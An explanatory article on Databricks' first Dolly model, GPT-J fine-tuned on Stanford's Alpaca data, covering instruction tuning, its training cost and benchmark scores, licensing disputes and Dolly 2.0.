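# Mike Conover and the first Databricks Dolly: GPT-J tuned on Stanford's Alpaca data

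## The models and data behind Dolly, 2021 to March 2023

Dolly was a language model that the software company Databricks released on 24 March 2023. A team under Mike Conover built it from GPT-J, a free model then almost two years old, by training it briefly on about 52,000 example requests and answers from Alpaca, a Stanford University project. GPT-J on its own was poor at doing what a user asked. After the extra training it could draft a letter or answer a question somewhat as ChatGPT did. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took this as a sign that following instructions depends more on a small set of good examples than on a large or recent model. Both GPT-J and the Alpaca data came from work that other groups had published since 2021.

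### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. What it learns is stored in a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given and has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

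Given the line "Suggest a name for a bakery," a base model might continue with "Suggest a slogan for the same bakery. Explain your choices in 50 words," because such lines often appear on the web in lists of classroom exercises. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on pairs of a request and a good response. Given the same line afterwards, the model might answer "The Early Loaf." Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

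The model still predicts one token after another, but now a response always follows the request. If x is the request and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of a good response, training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability that the model gives to each token of the response.

Real base models behave like the one in the bakery example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior but did not handpick the output. GPT-J also failed when Conover and colleagues asked it for a short blurb for an ad selling a Nikon camera. It produced what reads like a forum thread, in which someone worries about a scam.

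### GPT-J

EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, released GPT-J in June 2021. The leading model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had been announced the year before. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and let developers use the model only through a web service, while EleutherAI published GPT-J's weights and code. Training took about five weeks on Google's specialized chips, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). The training text was the Pile, an 825 GiB English collection from 22 sources, which EleutherAI's researchers described in *The Pile* (2021).

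EleutherAI's download page, *GPT-J 6B*, lists the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone run it, modify it and build a product on it. Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, defended the release against worries about misuse. According to InfoQ, he argued that models of this type are too simple to keep from bad actors, that several well-funded organizations had already trained larger ones, and that researchers with little money needed a model they could study for safety.

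GPT-J was a good model for its size. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, it scored 66.1%, compared with 67.4% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 78.9% for the full GPT-3. Leahy called it the best open model of its kind "by a pretty wide margin" in VentureBeat's *EleutherAI claims new NLP model approaches GPT-3-level performance*. But EleutherAI now warns users that GPT-J, a base model, will not respond the way ChatGPT does because it has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and that it is not fit for direct use with the public.

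### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI addressed the same problem with InstructGPT, a set of fine-tuned GPT-3 models it presented in early 2022. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task." Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data and trained the models in three steps.

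In the first step, the labelers wrote good responses to prompts that they or OpenAI's customers had written. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their responses for 16 epochs, or passes through the whole set. This step by itself is instruction tuning as defined above.

For the second step they used 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then trained a separate reward model on these rankings to give each response a score r. For every pair of responses, training reduced −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This penalty grows as the preferred response's score falls relative to the other's.

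The last step was reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its state after the first step, because optimizing too hard for the score can produce text that the reward model rates highly but people do not like.

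Labelers preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from customers using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Models trained with only the first step also beat GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. This result matters for Dolly, which had no reward model or reinforcement learning.

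The extra training took far less computation than the original. Ouyang and colleagues put the first step at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning at 60, roughly 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. They also noticed that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data was over 96% English and contained little code. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with more careful prompting. This looks like elicitation, which means bringing out an ability a model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

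ChatGPT followed in November 2022. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (Alipour, Pendar and Roy, 2024) describes the training of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, in the same three steps. ChatGPT showed a very wide public what an instruction-following model could do, and Google and others soon released their own. All of these models were proprietary, so a company that wanted to use one on its contracts or customer records had to send them to the provider. Conover and colleagues argued that many companies would find this unpalatable, since the data most worth giving to an AI model was often their most sensitive. They added that companies differ in how they weigh quality against cost and in the behavior they want. The concern about handing over data was reasonable, though Databricks had a commercial interest in raising it, because it sells the platform on which it invited customers to train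 such models.

### Self-Instruct: examples from the model itself

A company or university that wanted its own InstructGPT could easily get a base model, but it had no team of trained labelers and no stream of prompts from paying customers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found a way to do almost without either. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example, and had GPT-3 generate the rest. Although GPT-3 was a base model that could barely follow an instruction, it could continue a list of them.

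In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two written by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. It numbers them Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt at "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and each new entry is a candidate instruction.

A second prompt then gives 31 labeled instructions to GPT-3 and has it decide whether the new one is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes the worked example by starting with an input and then adding the output. This order worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. So for these tasks it lists the possible answers first and then writes an input to fit each one.

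Finally, the program filters the results. It adds a new instruction to the pool only if its overlap with every existing instruction is below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. It also drops exact duplicates, tasks whose output repeats the input, and tasks that mention images or graphs, which a text model cannot handle. The remaining tasks go into the pool, and the loop starts again.

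Wang and colleagues produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, at a cost of about $600. One of them checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data, for another $338, raised its score on a standard set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The InstructGPT version closest to it in method scored 40.8. On 252 more everyday requests, human judges put the tuned model only 5% behind that version.

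The data worked surprisingly well despite its many wrong answers. Wang and colleagues noted that even the faulty cases were mostly in the right format or partly correct. If the model mainly has to learn that a request calls for a response, and roughly what a response looks like, a wrong fact in an example does limited damage. On the everyday requests, the gains from more instructions almost leveled off after 16,000, but better answers did help. When the researchers had text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, rewrite all the outputs, the GPT-3 model they trained on the new version did 10% better. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

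### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford published *Alpaca* on 13 March 2023. They started from the same 175 hand-written tasks but had text-davinci-003 write the new instructions as well as the outputs. They also simplified the procedure, which made it cheaper, and produced 52,000 different instructions with outputs for less than $500 in OpenAI fees.

Alpaca's base model was the smallest version of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released to researchers the month before. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) set out to train fairly small models on much more text than usual, so that they would be cheap to run. The smallest, with seven billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens, about two and a half times as many as GPT-J, which took 82,432 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Fine-tuning it to make Alpaca took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 chip-hours,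 and cost less than $100.

Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, used the model's own makers as judges, and covered only single requests with no follow-up. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it might be limited, and they reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. The near tie is weak evidence that Alpaca knew as much as OpenAI's model, but better evidence that a model of this size could learn to respond in much the same manner for under $600 in total.

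The researchers published the data and the training recipe at once, under terms that prohibited commercial use. They also listed unanswered questions, including "What properties of a base model do you need?"

### The question Alpaca left open

LLaMA was an unusually strong model for its size, and Alpaca's success might have depended on that. The table compares LLaMA's published scores with those of GPT-J and the full GPT-3. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge. EleutherAI cautions that scores may not be directly comparable when different groups ran the tests.

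| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | LLaMA (7 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 66.1% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| WinoGrande | 65.3% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| PIQA | 76.5% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

On these tests the small LLaMA came close to GPT-3, but GPT-J was well behind on the first two. There were other reasons for doubt. Wang and colleagues had warned that their method might work best with larger models, and noted that instruction tuning on human-written data also helped larger models more. Touvron and colleagues found that the largest LLaMA could follow basic instructions before any fine-tuning, so Alpaca's examples may only have strengthened an existing ability.

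InstructGPT, however, suggested that tuning could make even a small model follow instructions well. Its smallest version was much smaller than GPT-J and shared GPT-3's older design, and labelers still preferred it to the full GPT-3. But it was trained on human demonstrations and rankings, which Alpaca did not use. The direct way to test whether Alpaca's results depended on LLaMA was to keep Alpaca's data and replace LLaMA with an older, weaker model of about the same size. GPT-J was such a model, and anyone could download it.

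Conover, who led the Databricks team that ran this test, had worked for years with data about large networks of people. He describes his career in *How AI is Eating Finance*, a Latent Space podcast interview. His doctoral research, with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA, used Twitter data to study the structure of propaganda and misinformation campaigns. At LinkedIn he worked on the models that choose what users see in their home feed. He also worked on a paper there that grouped 500 million job changes into a network of labor flows and used it to predict changes in the market value of S&P 500 companies. He then directed machine learning for financial products at Workday, a business software company, before moving to Databricks, where he worked on open-source language models. His team released Dolly 11 days after Alpaca appeared.

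## The release of 24 March 2023: training, outputs and scores

Conover's team fine-tuned GPT-J on Alpaca's 52,000 examples for one epoch. This took 30 minutes on a cloud machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card*. The team later trained another version for ten epochs on the same hardware. They named the model after Dolly the cloned sheep because they saw it as an open-source clone of Alpaca.

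### The training recipe

The team put every example into the same template. It opens with a short notice that an instruction follows and a direction to write a response that "appropriately completes the request." The instruction and the response follow in that order, each under its own heading, and a marker shows the end. When someone uses the finished model, the software fills in the template only as far as the response heading, and the model continues the text from there. GPT-J could already continue text before this training, in which all 52,000 examples had an answer after that heading.

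The end marker teaches the model to stop after a complete response, which a base model isn't trained to do. When Conover and colleagues prompted GPT-J for a tweet announcing Dolly, it produced what looks like an assignment about a tweet, followed by a tutorial on turning words into vectors. Dolly learned to produce the marker at the end of its response, and the software shows the user only the text before it. If no marker appears, the published code stops the model after 256 tokens.

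A later copy of the training code (Databricks, 2023) measures the model's errors only on the response and the end marker, so the model is not trained to write instructions. The code also drops any example that exceeds the model's length limit, because shortening it would remove the end marker. Whoever starts the run sets the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples each GPU processes at once.

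### Fitting the training into memory

A single A100 can run GPT-J but cannot train it in this way. The weights in Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b* take up a 12.2 GB file, at two bytes for each of about 6.1 billion parameters. That fits easily in the 40 GB of memory on each A100 in Databricks' machine.

Training needs several more numbers for every parameter. The standard training algorithm, Adam, keeps a second and more precise copy of the parameter. It also keeps two running averages, one of the parameter's recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if the parameter changed slightly. A rule of thumb in the Kempner Institute's *Kempner LLM Distributed Training Workshop* allows two bytes for the weight and four for each of the three extra numbers:

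2 + 3 × 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

14 bytes × 6.1 billion parameters ≈ 85 GB

That is more than twice the memory of one GPU. The gradients add another 12 GB at two bytes each, and the intermediate results of the calculation also take up memory.

Databricks used DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library, with a method called ZeRO that divides the stored numbers among the eight GPUs. The simplest alternative, giving each GPU a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples, saves time but no memory, since every GPU still needs the whole 85 GB. Stage 1 of ZeRO divides only Adam's extra numbers, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3, which Databricks used, divides the weights too. Each GPU then stores about 11 GB of the 85 GB, plus 1.5 GB of gradients. When the calculation reaches one of GPT-J's 28 layers, the GPUs send each other their pieces of that layer, use them, and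 delete them. The extra traffic takes time, but most of the memory stays free for the examples.

In the notes published with the first version of the code, Databricks also explained how to train on cheaper chips. Four A10 GPUs with 24 GB each have 96 GB in total, slightly less than the weights, gradients and Adam optimizer's state require. Databricks therefore recommended moving the optimizer's state to the machine's main memory, which is larger but slower. An epoch then takes about seven hours.

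### What the training cost

The release post mentioned 30 minutes of training on one machine, but on the same day Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi told VentureBeat (2023) that the job had taken "30 bucks, one server and three hours." The ten-epoch version must have taken longer than the original, about five hours if each epoch ran at the same speed.

Outsiders also repeated the training. Engineers at Outerbounds, which sells machine-learning infrastructure, ran Databricks' code on two sets of rented GPUs, as described in *Training a Large Language Model With Metaflow, Featuring Dolly*. *Dolly Replication* is a separate model, made from GPT-J and the Alpaca data on a workstation with two A6000 GPUs. The table converts all these runs into GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour).

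| Run | Epochs | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks, original | 1 | 8 A100 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| Databricks, later version | 10 | 8 A100 | about 5 hours (estimate) | about 40 |
| Ghodsi's figure, if on the same machine | not given | 8 A100 | 3 hours | 24 |
| Databricks, older chips | 1 | 8 V100 | about 3.5 hours | 28 |
| Databricks, cheaper chips | 1 | 4 A10 | about 7 hours | 28 |
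| Outerbounds | 1 | 8 V100 | 3 hours 15 minutes | 26 |
| Outerbounds | 10 | 3 A100 | about 30 hours | 90 |
| *Dolly Replication* | not given | 2 A6000 | 6 hours | 12 |

Ghodsi's figures of three hours and $30 do not exactly fit any of these runs. Three hours on eight A100s would be enough for about six epochs, but Databricks described versions trained for one and ten. One epoch on eight V100s takes close to three hours, but Outerbounds paid about $100 for that run. Outerbounds' ten-epoch run on A100s cost about $200, or $2.20 per GPU-hour. At that price, Databricks' original run would have cost about $9 and its ten-epoch version about $90. Ghodsi's $30 is between the two and was probably a round number for a small job.

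The uncertainty hardly affects the argument, because a small company or a university lab could have afforded every run in the table. Outerbounds also gave a general estimate of $500 to $1,000 for training Dolly, which is well above both of its own bills but still modest. All these figures cover only the last step, since Databricks got GPT-J and the Alpaca data for free.

### What Dolly wrote

In the release post, Conover and colleagues showed responses from GPT-J and Dolly to the same five requests, one of which was for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. GPT-J produced a conversation about Poe's life and work, in which one speaker advises, "You should never try to write a love letter to a dead person." Dolly wrote a letter that begins "Dearest Edgar Allan Poe" and ends with "Sincerely" and a space for the sender's name. The body is stranger, as the writer recalls first meeting Poe and knowing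 at once that "I never wanted to see you again," then admits to an obsession and predicts that Poe will do great things.

Another request was for five science fiction books to read next. GPT-J continued the text in the voice of someone who procrastinates and has read nothing all year. Dolly gave a numbered list of five titles with their authors, but the second and fourth entries were both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and the third was *The Lord of the Rings*, which is fantasy.

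These pairs are good evidence that fine-tuning changed how GPT-J responds to requests, but they don't show how often Dolly succeeds. The published code picks each token partly at random, so the same request can get a good response one time and a poor one the next, and Conover and colleagues did not report how many requests or attempts they tried. The comparison also put GPT-J at a disadvantage, since base models often do better with a prompt written to suit them. OpenAI included such a prompt in its tests of InstructGPT, but Databricks published no similar comparison for Dolly. Conover and colleagues did say that the improvement over GPT-J was notable, rather than the quality of the text.

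Databricks included another set of examples in the model card and warned that they contain mistakes. Asked to sort four items into scientific concepts and products, Dolly put the gene-editing technique CRISPR with the products. From a passage about the painter Jean-Michel Basquiat, it extracted all six people but missed Port-au-Prince, where his father was born. It answered a request for a one-line summary with two sentences, the first mostly copied from the passage. Asked to reword "Go to bed!" for a four-year-old, Dolly wished the child good night and left out the order. The mistakes are in the content, and in most of these cases a reader could still guess the request from the response, which was rarely true of GPT-J.

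Databricks also listed what the model struggles with:

- prompts with complicated syntax
- programming, mathematics, and dates and times
- factual accuracy, including hallucination, which means presenting invented material as fact
- open-ended questions
- lists of a specific length
- imitating a style, and humor

The book list illustrates Dolly's trouble with lists. The entry on open-ended questions is more awkward, because the release post named "open Q&A" among the abilities Dolly shared with InstructGPT. Dolly attempted such questions, whereas GPT-J tended to drift off topic, but Dolly's answers were unreliable. Databricks advised against using Dolly in education or in anything that affects people's well-being.

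One epoch may also have been too little for some requests. Outerbounds saved its model at several points in training and asked each version for a story about someone who cannot see the random forest because of the decision trees, a pun on two machine-learning methods. After one epoch, the model explained how random forests work. After five, it wrote about a man named Anil, lost in a forest of decision trees. After ten, it wrote a longer story about an engineer named John. Each version gave only one response to this one prompt, so chance may explain part of the difference. But Outerbounds's engineers saw a general trend toward longer and more detailed responses, closer to those of OpenAI's models. They attributed this to distillation, since an OpenAI model had written the Alpaca data.

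### The benchmark scores

Databricks also ran Dolly on seven standard tests from EleutherAI's evaluation software. HellaSwag (plausible continuations), WinoGrande (pronouns) and PIQA (physical knowledge) also appear in the comparison of GPT-J and LLaMA above. OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests contain school-level science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a plain average in the last row. GPT-NeoX-20B is a larger EleutherAI base model with 20 billion parameters.

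| Test | GPT-J | Dolly, 1 epoch | Dolly, 10 epochs | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 38.2 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.2 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.3 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 40.9 |
| WinoGrande | 65.1 | 63.4 | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| HellaSwag | 66.3 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| PIQA | 76.1 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |

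The fine-tuning barely changed the average score. After one epoch, Dolly scored below GPT-J on ARC-Easy, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, and its higher average came from OpenBookQA and BoolQ. Its average on the other five tests fell from 61.2% to 60.6%. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so Dolly's gain of 4.6 points there is 23 more correct answers. EleutherAI's scores for GPT-J differ from Databricks' by up to 0.4 points, which is more than the one-epoch change on PIQA. The ten-epoch version did somewhat better and scored below GPT-J only on WinoGrande.

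Dolly and GPT-J had nearly the same scores but plainly behaved differently, so Databricks concluded that the benchmarks had "meaningful limitations" as measures of a model that writes text. The scoring method supports this conclusion, because the model never has to write a response. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. A model can therefore do well even if it would respond to a real question with a forum thread. GPT-NeoX-20B has the best average in the table, although it is only a base model.

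Alternatively, the scores may have hardly changed because Dolly had gained little knowledge or common sense, which these tests mostly measure. Fine-tuning would then have changed the form of GPT-J's output but left its abilities about the same. Dolly's errors also suggest this, since it usually gave the right kind of response but got details wrong.

Under both explanations, the behavior changed and these tests do not measure the change. The explanations differ on how much the change matters. A model that reliably attempts the task is far more useful than one that does not to someone who wants a first draft of an advertisement, but the form of the answer matters much less to someone who needs a correct answer about dates or chemistry. A better test would have people grade free responses separately on whether they do what the request asked and whether they are correct. Databricks published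 no such grades with Dolly.

### What Databricks claimed

Conover and colleagues took Dolly as a sign that "much of the qualitative gains" in ChatGPT and other leading models may come from examples of following instructions, and not from a bigger or better-tuned base model. They were less cautious in the summary at the top of the post, where they said that anyone could give an old open model "magical ChatGPT-like instruction following ability" in 30 minutes with high-quality data.

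The evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that a model does not have to be new or very large to start following instructions. GPT-J was neither, and a short training run on Alpaca's data was enough. The claim about ChatGPT is harder to support because Databricks could not inspect that model's weights or training data, and in its post Databricks compared Dolly's outputs only with GPT-J's. Dolly is a good reason to credit instruction data for ChatGPT's "qualitative gains" if the phrase means only that ChatGPT responds to requests, but the flat benchmark scores give little support for doing so if it also covers how often ChatGPT is right.

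The post is also inconsistent about whether the data gave GPT-J new abilities or elicited existing ones. Conover and colleagues wrote that they had modified GPT-J "ever so slightly to elicit" abilities such as brainstorming, but in the same sentence called these abilities "not present in the original model." Dolly received little training and its scores moved little, so most of the change more likely came from eliciting existing abilities. The data was also worse than the post implied. Databricks acknowledged in the model card that Alpaca contains factual errors, nonsensical responses and wrong calculations. Dolly still learned to follow instructions from it, much as GPT-3 had from the faulty Self-Instruct examples.

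In its notes on the first version of the code, Databricks expected Alpaca to write better text than Dolly, because Alpaca's base model, LLaMA, was trained on much more text than Dolly's, GPT-J, and had "years of scientific advances behind it." Alpaca and Dolly learned from the same examples, so any such advantage would have to come mainly from the base model.

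## Reception, licence limits and the case for open models, 2023

News coverage of Dolly gave little sign that Databricks expected Alpaca to write better text than Dolly. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources an AI it says is as good as ChatGPT* (2023), published on release day, quoted the company as calling its model "as magical as ChatGPT." In the model card, however, Databricks described Dolly as "not a state-of-the-art generative language model" and said it had not designed Dolly to compete with more modern models.

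Databricks' own wording was partly to blame. "Magical" fits typing a request and getting a response, which Dolly did offer. In the headline, it became a claim about quality, which neither the benchmark scores nor Databricks' list of weaknesses supported. SiliconANGLE also quoted Databricks as saying that such a model needs "just a few thousand examples" of the desired behavior. Databricks had trained Dolly on about 52,000 examples and had published no test with fewer.

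Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog on language models, was more measured in a short note that day on the post by Conover and colleagues. He wrote that instruction tuning had turned a model that was "extremely difficult to interact with" into something that felt a lot more like ChatGPT. But he thought it was a shame that the team had reused Alpaca's "license-encumbered" examples. He expected someone to make a freely licensed set before long, and Databricks did so itself 19 days later.

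### Who could use Dolly, and for what

Dolly combined work from EleutherAI, Stanford, OpenAI and Databricks, and several sets of terms applied to it.

| Part | Terms | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J's weights | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed | Anyone who passes on GPT-J or a modified version |
| Dolly's training code | Open source | Anyone who passes on the code |
| Alpaca's data | CC BY-NC 4.0, no commercial use | Anyone who needs the license to copy or adapt the data |
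| Dolly's weights | CC BY-NC 4.0, no commercial use | Anyone who needs the license to copy or adapt the weights |
| Outputs of OpenAI's models | No use in developing competing models | OpenAI's customers, including the Stanford researchers |

The licences on GPT-J and the training code both allowed use in a commercial product. The second licence covered only the training code, so a company could run the code on other data without accepting Alpaca's terms.

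Dolly's noncommercial limit came from the Alpaca data, which was under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets people copy and adapt a work if they credit its makers and do not use it commercially. In an early version of its notes on the code, Databricks pointed out this limit and said that Dolly was "intended exclusively for research purposes." It later put the same license on its download page for the weights. SiliconANGLE was therefore wrong to report that anyone could use Dolly "for any purpose." The mistake was easy to make, because Databricks called Dolly an open-source clone of Alpaca in its release post and did not mention the limit there.

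OpenAI's terms work differently because they are a contract, which normally binds only the people who agree to it. *Dolly Replication* quotes the terms as not letting customers "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI." The Stanford researchers had agreed to them when they paid OpenAI to generate the Alpaca data, but someone who only downloads that data has not. A company with its own OpenAI account has also accepted the terms, but it is debatable whether they cover outputs that somebody else obtained.

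The copyright questions are just as unsettled. A Creative Commons license matters only where someone would otherwise need permission under copyright or a similar right. US copyright law requires a human author, and an OpenAI model generated nearly all of the Alpaca data, so there may be little in it for Stanford to license. If copyright protects the data, a court would still have to decide whether training on it needs permission and whether the finished weights count as an adaptation of it. Copyright may not protect weights at all, since no person writes them.

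VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0* called models trained on ChatGPT's output a "legal gray area" and quoted Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi as saying that "the whole community has been tiptoeing around this." A researcher could perhaps accept the uncertainty, but a company about to build a product would have had to risk an unfavourable court ruling and go against the stated wishes of both Stanford and Databricks.

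The dispute over distillation continued after Dolly. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train a competing model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing the same with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Because these companies allegedly collected the outputs themselves, the providers' terms apply to them fairly directly. The case against Dolly would have been weaker, because Databricks used a dataset that others had collected and published.

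These licence limits conflicted with the release post, in which Conover and colleagues hoped that models like Dolly would become "a commodity every company can own and customize." Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (*Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use*, 2023) that the most common question about Dolly was whether people could use it commercially, and that "the answer was unfortunately 'no.'" The hope is more plausible if it refers to the method. A company could use Databricks' code to train GPT-J on its own examples and sell the result, but it would have to write those examples, whereas Databricks had got its own for free.

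At first, people could not simply download Dolly. On release day, SiliconANGLE told readers who wanted to try the model to write to an address at Databricks. The early notes on the code explained how to train Dolly but had no link to the weights, while a later version from Databricks sends readers to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Conover mentioned the change in Latent Space's *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*, a podcast interview from mid-April, and said hundreds of people had written to the address before then. Databricks must therefore have made the weights downloadable within about three weeks of the release.

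Conover's team had asked Meta for LLaMA's weights and heard nothing back, which was one reason it used GPT-J. Conover also knew from earlier work that GPT-J wrote grammatical text, and he found the project "much more interesting if anybody can build it."

### Dolly 2.0

Databricks released Dolly 2.0 on 12 April 2023. The team replaced GPT-J with Pythia 12B, an EleutherAI model with twice as many parameters, and replaced the Alpaca data with about 15,000 examples that Databricks employees had written. The change of data removed the limit on commercial use.

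Conover's team set up online forms for the kinds of task in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming and answering questions about a passage. Databricks employees wrote both the requests and the responses. Conover told Latent Space that the company ran a contest with a leaderboard and that Ghodsi emailed employees twice a day to encourage them. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ghodsi compared the exercise to "a reverse Jeopardy." Databricks' description of the dataset lists eight categories, seven from the InstructGPT paper and one for anything else. The company told contributors not to take information from any website except Wikipedia.

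Conover found good summaries especially hard to collect because the writer has to read a long text and think about it, whereas an employee could pick out the names in a Wikipedia passage while watching television. He also wanted long answers because he had noticed that a model tuned on short answers gives short answers. When an employee asked how to build a campfire, the answer in the dataset was four paragraphs long.

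The examples also carried their writers' opinions. Denny Lee, who works on open-source software at Databricks, said on the podcast Changelog that he had written about espresso and recommended one type of coffee grinder over another. He agreed that this put bias into the data. In the model card for Dolly 2.0, Databricks also warned of typos and factual errors.

Ghodsi estimated that collecting and checking the data had cost millions of dollars, according to ThePrint. Even at two million, that is more than $130 per example, compared with about one cent in OpenAI fees for each of Alpaca's. Much of the cost was presumably employees' time, and Ghodsi was a chief executive promoting the result. Still, most companies could not have done the same, so they benefited when Databricks gave the data away.

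Databricks published the examples under CC BY-SA 3.0, a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use but requires anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the same terms. *Dolly*, an entry in the European OSAI Index of how open AI models are, lists the weights under the MIT License, which has very few conditions. Databricks had removed the restrictions imposed by OpenAI's terms and the noncommercial license, but it could not resolve some legal uncertainty over Pythia's training data. EleutherAI had trained Pythia, like GPT-J, on the Pile, which contains copyrighted text whose owners never agreed to its use.

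Willison (2023), in *Free Dolly*, called Dolly 2.0 "MUCH more interesting" than the original and attributed the difference to its data. He had got the model running, slowly, on a small rented GPU. Willison (2023), in *Running Dolly 2.0 on Paperspace*, also quoted Databricks' claim to "the first open source, instruction-following LLM" tuned on human-written instructions and licensed for commercial use. The qualifications in that claim matter because Google's FLAN-T5 was already an openly licensed model that followed instructions. Conover said that the data behind FLAN had more than a thousand tasks but very brief responses, such as the single word "positive" for the sentiment of a sentence, and that its makers had synthesized many of them. Dolly 2.0 was new mainly because it had free data for the longer, conversational answers people expected after ChatGPT.

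On Changelog, Lee misremembered the history. He said that Databricks could share the first Dolly's weights but not its data, because the data was not public and was, he believed, the same data ChatGPT used. Stanford had published the Alpaca data, and anyone could download it for noncommercial use. An earlier OpenAI model had written it, but it was not ChatGPT's training data. Lee was right that the difficulty came from OpenAI, but the problem was permission to use the data, not access to it. He also said that Databricks had trained Dolly 2.0 on "the same old model," when it had switched to Pythia.

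### The case for open models

In the release post, Conover and colleagues went beyond the worry about handing sensitive data to a provider and wrote that "most ML users are best served long term by directly owning their models." An owner, unlike a provider's customer, decides when the model changes and what goes into its training. But the post didn't give enough support for "most", because an owner also has to pay for the hardware and find people who can run the model.

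On Latent Space, Conover was more selective. He thought a company processing public forum posts should use whatever model worked best, and he called OpenAI's models "incredibly powerful." He saw a need for in-house models where the data amounted to a company's "state secrets" or where regulations kept it from going to a third party. He added that some people just wanted to avoid their own purchasing department. He thought Dolly 2.0's clear license was a big part of why the response had been so positive, since people "like to be able to move confidently."

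Providers were already trying to address the privacy concern. Lee said that OpenAI and Microsoft would agree, for a higher price, not to train on a customer's data. In the same Changelog episode, Beyang Liu of Sourcegraph, which sells tools for searching code, said that his company had negotiated terms under which its model providers do not keep customers' code after answering a request. Some of Sourcegraph's large customers still wanted to host everything themselves. Liu had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for alternatives, since Sourcegraph's own product was built partly on proprietary models. His account suggests that the demand was real but came from only some companies, not most.

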